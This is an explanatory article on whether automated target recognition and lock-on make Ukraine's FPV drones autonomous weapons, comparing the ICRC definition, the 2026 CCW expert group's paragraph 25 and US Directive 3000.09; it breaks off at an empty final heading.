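# Whether Ukraine's automated target recognition makes its drones autonomous weapons

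## How target recognition enters a drone strike, and why the label matters

Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022, and small drones have become one of its main weapons. The most common type Ukrainian industry builds is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a cheap quadcopter that a pilot steers through a live video feed, often straight into the target. Ukrainian companies made more than 1.5 million of them in 2024. Some carry a small computer that runs target recognition software, which finds objects in sensor data and classifies them as, for example, tanks, trucks or soldiers. Some can also lock on, meaning the software keeps a designated object in view and steers the drone to it without further piloting.

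An autonomous weapon usually means one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Whether Ukraine's drones qualify depends on whose definition one uses and on which parts of an attack the software carries out.

### The steps of a strike

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers about these tools. Most of the figures in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* are from 2024, but the sequence of an attack has not changed since. An attack has seven steps, and software can do some of what a person does at each one in a manually flown attack.

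| Step | What a person does | What software can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Flies over an area and watches the video | Flying a set route; sorting many video feeds so that analysts see the busy ones first |
| Detect | Notices something that is not background | Marking objects in the picture |
| Classify | Judges what the object is | Assigning the object to a class |
| Select | Decides to attack this object | Picking whatever matches a stored description |
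| Approach | Steers by hand, correcting for wind and movement | Lock-on |
| Hit | Flies the drone into the target or releases a bomb | Steering the final dive; timing the release |
| Assess | Watches the footage and logs the damage | Judging the damage from images |

Ukrainian forces use some of this software every day and some of it hardly at all. Yuriy Myronenko, then a deputy defence minister, told the BBC in autumn 2025 that AI was analysing more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month. According to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, troops were also using lock-on for the last few hundred metres of a flight. One developer said the goal was a drone that, after a soldier pressed a button, would find its target, bomb it, assess the damage and fly home. Myronenko said no such system existed yet, although Ukraine had "partly implemented it in some devices".

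### Detecting, classifying, tracking, selecting

A pilot may notice a truck by a treeline, take it for a Russian one and turn towards it in a couple of seconds, and would probably describe this as one act. Software splits it into separate functions. Detection finds an object in part of the frame. Classification assigns the object a type and labels its box on the screen "truck". Tracking links the box in one frame of video to the box in the next, so that the software treats the moving truck as one object and can project where it is heading. CSIS groups these three functions together as automatic target recognition.

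Target selection is the decision to attack a particular truck, which is different from detecting and classifying it. Developers can check detection and classification against labelled pictures. CSIS found that Ukraine's defence ministry keeps a separate set of test footage, with tanks in unusual colours, in bushes and under anti-drone nets, and uses it to measure how often a model raises a false alarm. Nobody could build a similar answer key for selection, because the reasons for attacking a truck or leaving it alone are mostly outside the picture: who is driving, what the truck carries, who is standing beside it, and what else the drone could hit instead.

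Classification is a weak basis for that decision. Kate Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, said in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that the software could tell a tank from a human. Telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, remained unsolved, partly because most of the training material comes from cheap analogue cameras.

Still, a small change can hand target selection to the drone. If a drone carries a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that a weapon treats as marking a target, and an instruction to strike whatever matches, the person who launches it chooses only a kind of object, an area and perhaps a time limit. Which truck it hits depends on which one drives past. Its recognition software may be identical to the software in a drone that only draws boxes on a pilot's screen. The difference can be close to a setting. The BBC reported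 that a Ukrainian company makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically, but leaves automatic fire switched off for fear of hitting Ukrainian troops.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, treats a weapon as autonomous when sensor readings and a generalised target profile trigger the force. The user of such a weapon does not know beforehand exactly what it will strike, where, or when. The ICRC does not count weapons that are autonomous only in navigation or in locking on to a pre-defined target, or tools that help a person decide.

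Governments disagree on where selection begins. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, recorded a dispute at a May 2025 UN consultation over whether a definition of autonomous weapons should require a weapon to "identify" targets as well as select them. The United States, Israel, South Korea and Singapore wanted to include the word. Austria and Ireland saw it as a loophole, because each added requirement can exclude more weapons from the definition. The ICRC's delegates objected that identifying and selecting usually happen in a single process.

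### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often classify weapons by the human's role in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to strike it, and striking it. With a person *in* the loop, the weapon strikes only after someone has approved the target. With a person *on* the loop, the weapon can strike without approval, but someone watches and can stop it. With people *out of* the loop, nobody approves the target or can intervene after activation.

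This classification is hard to apply to a real drone. CSIS called current Ukrainian practice "human-in-the-loop" and explained that operators can override the autonomous functions, which is closer to what others mean by *on* the loop. Elsewhere CSIS described a drone that locks on from beyond the range of enemy jamming and then "proceeds without a human in the loop". All of this can be true of one flight in which the pilot chose the target, could correct the course for a while, and then lost the link. The phrases mean little unless the writer specifies which step they refer to.

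Supervision also takes time, and a drone strike leaves little. According to Varella, Human Rights Watch argued at the May 2025 consultation that the control a kill switch provides depends on how long the operator has to use it. A drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour covers its last 300 metres in under 14 seconds. The video signal can lag by two or three seconds, and jamming can leave the pilot no time to intervene at all.

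Having a human in the loop does not settle whether a weapon is autonomous or whether it is lawful. The ICRC counts the rapid-fire guns that shoot down incoming missiles at close range as autonomous weapons, or as weapons with an autonomous mode, although crews supervise nearly all such systems and can intervene. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany told the consultation that the law does not always require direct human control at the moment of a strike.

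### Why Ukraine automated the end of the flight

FPV drones are hard to fly because the pilot controls pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand, using a delayed video feed, often against a moving target. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots succeed only 30 to 50 percent of the time.

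Jamming accounts for much of this. A jammer transmits powerful radio energy on the frequencies a drone uses, drowning out the signal between drone and pilot. Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, and each one protects an area with a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. A pilot can fly for several kilometres without trouble and then lose contact with the drone just before it reaches its target. Ukrainian jammers sometimes cut off Ukrainian drones too, and hills and buildings block radio signals even without jamming.

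Lock-on lets a drone cross the jammed zone without a link to its pilot. Early recognition software worked at about 300 metres, which is the edge of that zone and left the pilot almost no margin. By 2024 the average range in combat had reached about one kilometre, so a pilot could choose the target while the picture was still clear and hand over the steering before the drone reached the jamming.

CSIS reports that the targeting module raises the success rate from 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, and that crews use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Those numbers come from interviews, some of them with companies that sell the equipment, and nobody has published a controlled comparison. The same figures suggest that the gain over a highly skilled pilot is closer to a doubling. That is still a large gain for a module that costs $50 to $100, and Ukraine is short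 of skilled pilots. Russia's advantage in manpower is usually estimated at about three to one, according to the Kyiv Independent. CSIS says soldiers can learn to operate a drone with autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

Jamming and the shortage of people are reasons to automate somewhat different tasks, though. Jamming that covers a small area is a reason to automate the approach and leave selection to the pilot, who can still see the target when choosing it. Lock-on makes the pilot's job easier, but each drone still needs a pilot to fly it out and point it at something. An army that wants one soldier to run many drones has to automate search and selection as well. Russia's long-range jammers, which cover much larger areas, are another reason to automate those tasks, because if the pilot never gets a clear picture of the target, there is nothing to lock on to.

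### What depends on the label

No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, although particular kinds, such as anti-personnel mines, are banned. Governments have discussed the subject for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Their latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). The conference agreed only to two more years of talks to "elaborate" a possible accord (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), and did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The US Department of Defense has its own rules, Directive 3000.09, but they don't bind Ukraine. Ukraine had no legal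 or policy definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS did its research.

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law, binds Ukraine and covers all means and methods of warfare, including AI, according to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*. Three of its duties matter most here. *Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects, and also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precaution* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian losses and, according to the ICRC's casebook on the law of war, cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the law prohibits it.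 A pilot whose link to the drone has failed can no longer cancel the attack, but neither can a gunner who has already fired a shell.

These duties fall on people, whatever the weapon is called, but an autonomous weapon requires people to fulfil them earlier. A pilot who picks out one truck can judge that truck, while someone who launches a drone with a target profile must judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. The ICRC considers this manageable for objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It warns against profiles for repurposed utility trucks, because fleeing civilians drive similar ones, and finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which profiles of people would not risk violations.

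The label will matter most if governments agree on rules. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) identifies the description of these weapons in paragraph 25 of the experts' draft report as the foundation for all the provisions that follow. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The ICRC had proposed additions that included a ban on lethal autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people. Under the ICRC's own definition, that ban would cover a drone that attacks any figure it classifies as a soldier, but not one that homes in on a soldier whom the pilot has marked on the screen.

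Calling a weapon autonomous has some consequences even without a new treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, reminded delegates in March that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already obliges states to review new weapons. Ukraine is a party to that protocol. The duty covers all new weapons, but reviewers of an autonomous one must also establish whether its users can understand and predict what will trigger it. The label seems to matter less for exports. The ICRC notes that the Arms Trade Treaty applies to autonomous weapons, as it does to other conventional arms. A Ukrainian company hoping to sell to the US armed forces would also have to deal with the directive.

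"Killer robot" is an accusation, and the UN secretary-general and the Pope have both called for binding rules on such weapons. But the word "autonomous" helps sell drones. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that she suspected marketing was behind much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones, and CSIS found that Ukrainians often use "autonomous" as a synonym for "unmanned". A drone that its manufacturer calls autonomous may well need a pilot to fly it to within a kilometre of a tank and point it at the target.

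## The description of autonomous weapons agreed in the UN talks in 2026

The closest thing governments have to a shared definition of an autonomous weapon is paragraph 25 of a report that the Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted in Geneva on 4 September 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the convention's Seventh Review Conference that the group had met formally for 30 days over three years.

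Paragraph 25 describes the weapons that the rest of the report is about, and the prohibitions and limits come elsewhere. In den Bosch repeatedly called it a "working characterization". On 31 August, the first day of debate in the final session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Pakistan's delegate explained why that differs from a definition. France's delegate added later that day that weapons outside the description still have to comply with international humanitarian law. So whether a drone fits paragraph 25 does not by itself determine whether it is lawful.

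The wording kept changing until the last evening. Delegates argued over a draft on 31 August and 1 September, and the chair, in den Bosch, was still rethinking it on 3 September. A few hours before adoption, he read out the understandings on which the group was proceeding, but quoted only phrases from the near-final paragraph. The adopted wording is in document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists as the final report. The drafts and the chair's statement are good evidence of what most of the paragraph means, but they can't replace the adopted text, and they don't settle two disputes, one about lethal force and one about timing.

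### How the wording changed

*Rolling text* (2025), the December draft by the expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), was shorter than the later versions and covered more.

| Element | December 2025 draft | Draft at the start of the last session | Changes in the last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the weapon consists of | A "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components | A combination of weapons and "functionally integrated" components | Chair proposes components that "operate together" |
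| What it does | It can identify, select and engage a target | Same | "Can" gives way to "is capable of" |
| What people don't do | No operator intervenes "in the execution of these tasks" | No human operating the system intervenes | Chair proposes "human being" |
| A person has set the target profile | Weapon still counts | Weapon still counts | Kept |
| A person has determined the specific target | No provision | Weapon doesn't count | "Specific group of targets" clarified; condition on timing disputed |
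| The weapon is used without killing anyone | Weapon still counts | Weapon still counts | Kept; "with lethal force" proposed for the opening sentence |
| Future changes | States may modify the text and exclude some types | States may also include further types | Kept |

The most important change for drones since the December draft is the added exclusion for a target that a person has determined. Norway's delegate called the newer text "a marked step back". In Norway's view, a weapon that can find and attack things by itself deserves attention even when an operator has given it a particular target, because it may search for a long time or over a wide area.

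### One weapon, several machines

The phrase "functionally integrated" was meant to cover weapons whose parts are in different places. Russia wanted the description to include a system that uses one unit to attack and others to choose targets or handle command. Mexico also wanted to make clear that the parts need not be physically joined. Israel worried that a loose test of function could include equipment that isn't really part of the weapon, because weapons use a great deal of outside information.

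On the afternoon of 31 August, in den Bosch replaced the phrase with "operate together", and the United Nations transcript shows that delegations from several camps accepted it. Australia had said shortly before that it did not understand the text to cover decision-support tools that supply information to an autonomous weapon. Under the new wording, moving a drone's recognition software from the aircraft to a computer on the ground, linked to it by radio, would not by itself take the pair outside paragraph 25.

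### The dispute over "identify"

The dispute at the May 2025 consultation over whether a weapon must identify targets as well as select them continued at the expert group's September session. In den Bosch issued a revision and further suggestions on consecutive days, then a note on the weapons' "critical functions". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes all of these. Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that delegates spent part of the session's last day on new wording from the ICRC. By December the draft joined the three verbs with "and".

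Norway's delegate later described this as a big concession. Identification had been listed as an alternative, so a weapon could meet the description without it. Now a weapon must identify, select and engage targets, and it isn't covered if a person performs any one of those functions or if its owner can plausibly argue that the machine doesn't perform it.

A munition that attacks any large warm object in a field selects and engages a target, but it cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor or a burning shed. A government that wanted to keep such a munition outside the description could say that the munition does not identify anything.

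South Africa's delegate proposed the stronger wording "positively identify", hoping to add certainty and reliability. Norway answered that adding "positively" would limit the description to weapons good enough to make a positive identification and exclude cruder ones, which it considered more worrying. In den Bosch did not include the change in the revision he showed that afternoon.

How much the extra verb narrows the description depends on what counts as identifying. If identifying and selecting are a single process, as the ICRC's delegates had argued, the warm-object munition identifies its target when it matches sensor readings to a stored profile. France's delegate seemed to read the text this way, describing systems that select a target "by identifying it in advance". Norway accepted the three-verb version because the paragraph also made clear that an operator setting the target's parameters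 does not by itself exclude a weapon from the description.

On that reading, the description mainly excludes equipment that performs only some of the steps from identifying a target to engaging it. Software that draws a box around a truck and labels it may have identified something, but it has neither selected nor engaged it. Excluding such software is hardly controversial, and a description limited to selecting and engaging would have excluded it too. The word "identify" makes a difference only for crude weapons that fire at things they cannot identify.

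### A class of targets and a chosen group

Subparagraph A is meant to separate two kinds of human input. A weapon still counts as autonomous even if a person designed or programmed it with "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof", but not if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or specific group of targets".

Türkiye and Israel insisted on keeping the exclusion. Brazil's delegate understood it as a way to leave out fire-and-forget weapons, such as missiles that need no guidance after launch, which armies have used for decades. The word "group" was a problem because, as Pakistan's delegate pointed out, soldiers normally define groups of targets by their characteristics. If "all enemy tanks" is a specific group, the exclusion cancels the rule on target profiles and the description "captures very little". The ICRC raised the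 same problem using the example of "tanks in general", and Switzerland used the example of all tanks in a populated area over a long period.

Several delegations wanted "group of specific targets" instead, so that a person would have to determine each member. In den Bosch declined, arguing that if each member is an individual target, the word "group" is redundant and the text might as well read "specific target or targets". Pakistan and Mexico suggested that wording, and Austria and Switzerland said they could support it. In den Bosch kept his own phrase and put an interpretation on record to address the ambiguity.

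He did so on the afternoon of 4 September. The United Nations transcript of the meeting was generated by speech-recognition software and is not an official record, but the passage is clear. A specific group is one that the personnel "have themselves determined", for instance "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A category or class within which the system decides what to identify, select and engage is not a specific group, and does not take the system outside the description.

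Three orders to strike tanks show where this puts the line:

- **One marked tank.** An operator sees a tank on a video screen, marks it and launches a weapon at it. A person has determined the specific target, so the weapon falls outside paragraph 25, even if software does all the steering from then on.
- **A formation that a commander has identified.** A commander sees six tanks moving along a road and orders an attack on that column. The weapon may choose which of the six to hit. It still falls outside, because people have determined the group.
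- **Any tank in this area.** A commander draws a box on a map, sets a time limit and sends a weapon to attack whatever tank it finds there. The weapon falls inside. The commander has chosen a class, a place and a time, and the machine has chosen the tank. It makes no difference if the box turns out to contain only one.

Some cases between these are still hard to classify. Norway's delegate gave his own examples on 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript. A vehicle with a particular licence plate is a specific target. "That convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" is a specific group, because its members share an identity and are together in space and time. Three particular combatants in different parts of the battlefield are not a group on this reading, so a weapon sent after all three would count as autonomous. But the chair's later wording does not include the condition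 of being in one place, so three people named by a commander could count as a group that personnel have themselves determined.

A formation may also break up. Suppose the six tanks leave the road and scatter into a wood where other tanks are hiding. The commander identified a formation, but the weapon now has to work out which tanks belong to it, and its sensors may only be able to identify something as a tank. In practice the order has become "any tank in this wood". The recorded understanding is about who determined the group, and doesn't cover a weapon that can't recognise the group once it arrives.

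In den Bosch's interpretation is not part of paragraph 25, but it fits the draft wording. It also gives the rule on target profiles a practical effect, which the broad reading of "group" would not. When he invited comments, only Türkiye took the floor, and its delegate began by saying that the statement would not be about paragraph 25. A government that later claims "all tanks" is a specific group will have to explain why it did not object to the chair's interpretation.

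### What a weapon can do, whatever its purpose

India and Israel wanted the paragraph to describe systems "designed to" identify, select and engage targets. Israel's delegate argued that weapons are normally defined by their design because design reflects intended use. India noted that the convention's protocol on incendiary weapons uses "primarily designed to", which had caused disputes, but maintained that "designed to" alone was different.

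China went further and proposed covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate gave the example of a device for marking targets or lighting up a battlefield, which might hit and kill someone but which nobody would consider the kind of highly lethal weapon the talks were about.

In den Bosch replied that designers' intentions are often unclear and that soldiers use weapons for other purposes anyway. His example was the 88-millimetre gun, an anti-aircraft weapon that turned out to be very effective against tanks. Norway's delegate also objected that most weapons are built to produce some physical effect, with no specific intention to kill people, so a test of intent would narrow the description to anti-personnel systems. The test would also be hard to apply, because intent is difficult to prove.

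The same argument then resumed over the word "can". The chair's revision of 31 August dropped it, describing components that "operate together to identify, select and engage". Ireland's delegate warned that "to" might be read as a reference to design and intent. The United Kingdom and Pakistan wanted "can" restored, while Israel and Greece preferred "to". By 4 September the phrase was "is capable of". In den Bosch stated for the record that those words "govern the whole of what follows", and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on design purpose or primary function.

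A manufacturer therefore can't take a drone outside paragraph 25 by selling it as a lock-on tool if the drone can also search for targets. How the drone is used also matters, because the exclusion applies "when" personnel determine the specific target, which ties it to a particular attack. On the most natural reading, a drone with both modes always fits the opening description but is excluded for each attack in which a person picks the target, so the same aircraft could be a lethal autonomous weapon system in one attack and not in another.

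The chair's statement does not address functions that the manufacturer has locked in the software, or functions that a short update would add. "Is capable of" could include a locked function, but perhaps not one that still has to be added. Norway's delegate had already said that the relationship between the two halves of subparagraph A was not entirely clear, and attributed this to "constructive ambiguity" left for later talks to resolve.

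### Lethal force and the moment of attack

The title of the talks includes the word "lethal", and several governments wanted the description to include it too. The United States, India and Israel asked for "with lethal force" after "engage a target". Russia initially preferred "causing death to a person". Others feared that such wording would exclude weapons that wound people or destroy equipment. Panama's delegate asked about a civilian who loses a limb but survives. Norway said that lethality should refer to a weapon's capacity to kill, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the description covered a weapon until after it had fired.

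In den Bosch added "with lethal force" to his revision and said he needed the phrase for consensus. He told the doubters that subparagraph B keeps a weapon inside the description even when a particular use causes only injury or damage. South Korea's delegate saw no contradiction, because a system able to use lethal force can also be used in ways that kill nobody. Switzerland suggested "with force" instead, and Brazil suggested "physical force". Belgium, which thought that even "lethal" in the weapon's name had been a major concession, worried that the new phrase would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal ones.

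On 4 September the chair said that "is capable of" also governs "the manner of engagement", which suggests that the description kept some phrase about force, though he didn't quote it. This matters little for an armed drone, because a drone that carries explosives can kill people whatever its crew aims it at, and so meets even the strictest of the capability wordings. China's version, which the group did not adopt, might have excluded a drone built to destroy tanks.

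The dispute about timing matters more in practice. Brazil's delegate described a loitering munition, a weapon that circles while it waits or searches for a target. If an operator gives it one specific target, the exclusion applies. But it might search for hours or days, and by the time it strikes, the circumstances the operator relied on may have changed. Fire-and-forget weapons usually reach their targets quickly, so their operators have a better idea of what will be there. Brazil proposed that the exclusion apply only if people also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

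In den Bosch turned this into "and the moment of engagement". Pakistan's delegate called the addition the most important improvement in the text, because the description would then exclude a weapon only if people chose both the target and the moment. Türkiye opposed the addition, saying it would extend the description to loitering munitions and fire-and-forget systems whose targets a person had designated. Singapore objected that no one can specify exactly when a missile or torpedo will hit a moving target. Israel thought that a person had already made the important judgement by choosing the target.

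As drafted, the addition would exclude fewer autonomous weapons from the description, although Nigeria and Belgium feared it would exclude more. A weapon would have to meet two conditions to be excluded, instead of one.

Britain proposed "circumstances of engagement" as a replacement, with support from Brazil, France and Canada. The United States suggested "timing of attack". Singapore proposed that personnel need only "take into account the anticipated circumstances". Brazil rejected this because it would allow operators to deploy a weapon once a target had been chosen, even if they could not predict the conditions of the attack.

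The chair's statement on 4 September explained "specific group of targets" at length but did not mention time or circumstances, so it doesn't show whether any of these versions was kept. The answer hardly matters for a drone that a pilot locks onto a visible tank a few hundred metres away, because the pilot knows the target and roughly when the drone will hit it. But it could determine whether paragraph 25 covers a drone sent to find one particular vehicle behind enemy lines. Without a condition on timing, paragraph 25 doesn't cover that drone, however long it searches.

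### What governments cut, and what they reserved

In den Bosch made the most visible deletion on 3 September, when he removed the former paragraph 34. Under the corresponding paragraph in the December draft, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" could weaken existing duties. He didn't name the delegations, but Türkiye had objected on the opening day to "must" and "shall" in a list of paragraphs that included this one. Austria, Brazil and the Philippines regretted the deletion, though the Philippine delegate accepted the chair's reasons, according to the United Nations transcript.

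Previous drafts would have restricted autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, but that limit had already been removed. In August the ICRC asked for it to be restored. The limit would have mattered for drones that hunt supply vehicles. A civilian lorry can become a lawful target while it carries ammunition and lose that status after unloading, and a weapon that recognises only "lorry" will not detect the change.

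Austria's delegate complained the following week that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the result was well below Austria's expectations. The delegate did not name those delegations. In the open debates, the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all sought changes that would have narrowed paragraph 25. They got some of these changes, but not a test of design purpose.

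Türkiye attached the most detailed conditions to its consent. Its delegate said on 4 September that the report neither creates nor changes any obligations. Türkiye reads "must" in the text as restating each state's existing duties, which for Türkiye exclude those in Additional Protocol I, a treaty it has not joined. It does not accept the text as evidence of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through consistent practice and a shared sense of obligation. It said only that the characterization in paragraph 25 was descriptive and did not prejudge future understandings. It also said that the report should not be a step towards a binding treaty and does not require anyone to share source code or training data.

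These conditions limit the report's legal use more than its use as a description. Türkiye rejected the idea that fitting the description has legal consequences by itself, but it did not contest the chair's distinction between a class and a chosen group.

### The review conference in November

The expert group recommended that the convention's review conference endorse the report's set of elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria's delegate told the United Nations preparatory meeting that another round of discussion would solve nothing and that the conference should open negotiations on a protocol, which would be a binding addition to the convention. Russia's delegate welcomed the report but saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions. Russia considered existing law sufficient and held that each state should decide for itself how to keep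 control of its weapons. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

The United States had made a narrower objection on 1 September. Its delegate said that control and human judgement help states to apply the law of armed conflict but "are not and should not be legal rules or standards". A treaty requiring a stated degree of human control would have created such a standard.

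The conference agreed to two more years of talks, until 2028, without opening negotiations on a protocol. Governments can go on drafting, but no one has promised to turn the draft into law, and under the consensus rule a single objection can prevent it. Paragraph 25 allows for later modification, so the line between "that column" and "any tank in this area" may still change.

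## The US directive and its line at the operator's choice of target

The United States distinguished a chosen formation from a class of targets for its own armed forces before the UN group drew much the same distinction. Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and its latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under that text, an operator selects a "specific target group" by picking out a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not by picking a model of tank, which is a type of target rather than a group.

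The directive sets internal rules for what US officials must check before troops receive a weapon, and it has no force in Ukraine. It is still a useful test for Ukrainian drones because its glossary individually addresses functions that Ukrainian companies have automated, such as tracking and terminal guidance. Paragraph 25 covers those functions only in general terms.

### Who selects the target

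The directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". One subtype is the operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which people can stop before it does unacceptable damage, even if it malfunctions. As under the ICRC's definition, a supervised weapon still counts as autonomous because it will fire if its supervisor does nothing.

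A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Target selection means the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement".

In the Pentagon glossary's definition of target selection, the words "for engagement" distinguish selecting a tank from merely recognising one. Because the definition treats selecting as a kind of identifying, it fits awkwardly with the US wish, in the UN talks, to list "identify" as a separate requirement.

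Under the Department of Defense's directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may by itself acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the targets the operator selects, time the shot and home in. If a drone crew is looking for vehicles, for example, the software might find four trucks, label them and draw a box around each. The pilot taps two of the boxes. The software then works out which of the two trucks to hit first, steers the drone into it and sets off the charge at the right moment. The weapon is still semi-autonomous because the pilot selected the targets.

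Suppose instead that the software ranks the four trucks and attacks the top one unless the pilot presses a button to stop it. The pilot sees the same screen and has about as much to do, but the software has selected the truck, so the weapon is autonomous. It is also operator-supervised if the pilot has time to intervene.

It is sensible to draw the line at the choice of target rather than at how much of the work is automated, because someone who picked a particular truck can be asked why, and can be blamed if it was full of civilians. But the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon sets no minimum time for the choice and no minimum picture quality. Under it, a pilot who taps every box the software draws has selected targets just as much as one who studies each truck for a minute.

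Many of Ukraine's simplest drones may not come under the directive. It excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, and gives laser-guided and wire-guided weapons as examples. An FPV drone that a pilot flies by hand into its target is probably excluded too. Adding a lock-on module would bring the drone within the directive as a semi-autonomous weapon.

### Missiles that find their target after launch

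With a simple homing missile, the gunner locks the seeker (the sensor in the missile's nose) onto a target before firing. The gunner fires a lock-on-after-launch missile before its seeker has detected anything.

Suppose a warship's radar picks up an enemy frigate 100 kilometres away and the captain orders an attack. A missile flying at 300 metres per second needs about five and a half minutes to get there, and a frigate doing 30 knots can move about five kilometres in that time. The missile flies to where the frigate should be, switches on its seeker and homes in on the ship it finds, so the seeker determines which ship is hit even though the captain chose the frigate.

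Under the directive, this missile is semi-autonomous if its crew relies on tactics that "maximize the probability that the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket" are the ones an operator selected. The acquisition basket is the area in which the seeker can pick up a target when it switches on. A crew can keep the basket small by switching the seeker on late, or can hold fire while a ferry is nearby. The missile itself doesn't have to recognise the captain's frigate. The classification depends on the crew's procedures and, in practice, on there being few other ships in the area.

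The clause has a gap because it sets no minimum probability. Crews must make the probability as high as they can, but in a crowded strait even the best tactics available might still leave a fair chance that the missile finds a tanker first.

A drone crew could use the same reasoning. Suppose a reconnaissance drone spots a truck parked in a yard, and an attack drone flies ten minutes to the yard and locks on to the truck it finds there. If there is only ever one truck in the yard, the case resembles the frigate. But if the truck left when the attack drone took off, driving away at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within about 6.7 kilometres of the yard, an area of some 140 square kilometres. A drone that searches that whole area will attack the first truck that fits, and the crew's original choice will have little influence on which truck it hits.

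The clause therefore covers, to some extent, a drone that locks on late in a small area where the crew knows what to expect, but not a drone sent out to hunt for targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, gives the older example of the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s and detects and destroys enemy radar transmitters. The article calls the Harpy arguably autonomous under the US definition. Both the Harpy and the anti-ship missile find their own targets in flight, but the captain had a particular ship in mind, while the Harpy's crew may know only that enemy radars are likely to be in the area.

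### Intention against capability

The US definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if the people responsible for it *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can select and engage targets by itself fits both definitions if the army using it always has a pilot choose the target.

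The review rules mostly resolve the overlap in favour of intention. A semi-autonomous weapon does not need senior review if the department does not intend it to work autonomously in any mode. Officials decide whether a review is necessary by using a flow chart to check whether the weapon is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". They are supposed to document the intention before formal development and again before fielding.

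The UN characterization starts instead from "what a system is capable of doing", in den Bosch's phrase in the United Nations transcript. It then excludes attacks in which people determine the specific target or group.

A drone could have a switch between two modes. In lock-on mode, it would fly at a vehicle the pilot has marked. In search mode, it would circle over an area and attack the first object its software classifies as a tank.

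| What the army intends | What the crew does | US directive | UN characterization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both modes | Marks a tank | Drone needs senior approval because of its search mode | Attack falls outside |
| Both modes | Switches to search | Drone needs senior approval | Attack falls inside |
| Lock-on only | Marks a tank | Semi-autonomous, no senior approval needed | Attack falls outside |
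| Lock-on only | Switches to search anyway | Approved as semi-autonomous; crew is using it without the necessary approval | Attack falls inside |

The Pentagon and UN tests give different results when the army intends crews to use both modes and a crew marks a tank. The Pentagon would treat the drone as a weapon with an autonomous mode, however rarely anyone used that mode, while the UN characterization would exclude this attack. The results also differ when a crew turns on a search mode that the army never meant it to use. The attack then fits the UN characterization, but the Pentagon would still class the drone as semi-autonomous. The directive forbids US commanders to let troops use or modify a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval, so the attack would break the rules, but the drone's classification would still depend on the use the army intended.

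This problem already arises with the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. According to Just Security, they can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still made the final decision to attack or abort. If crews use it that way, the Altius is a potentially autonomous weapon that people run as a semi-autonomous one.

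Intention works better as a test inside one army than between countries. A Pentagon official can read the developers' documents and forbid a mode of use. An outsider classifying a Ukrainian drone has to infer the intention from a manufacturer's brochure or from what soldiers tell reporters. Capability is easier for an outsider to check, at least if the drone and its software are available to examine.

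### What the classification triggers

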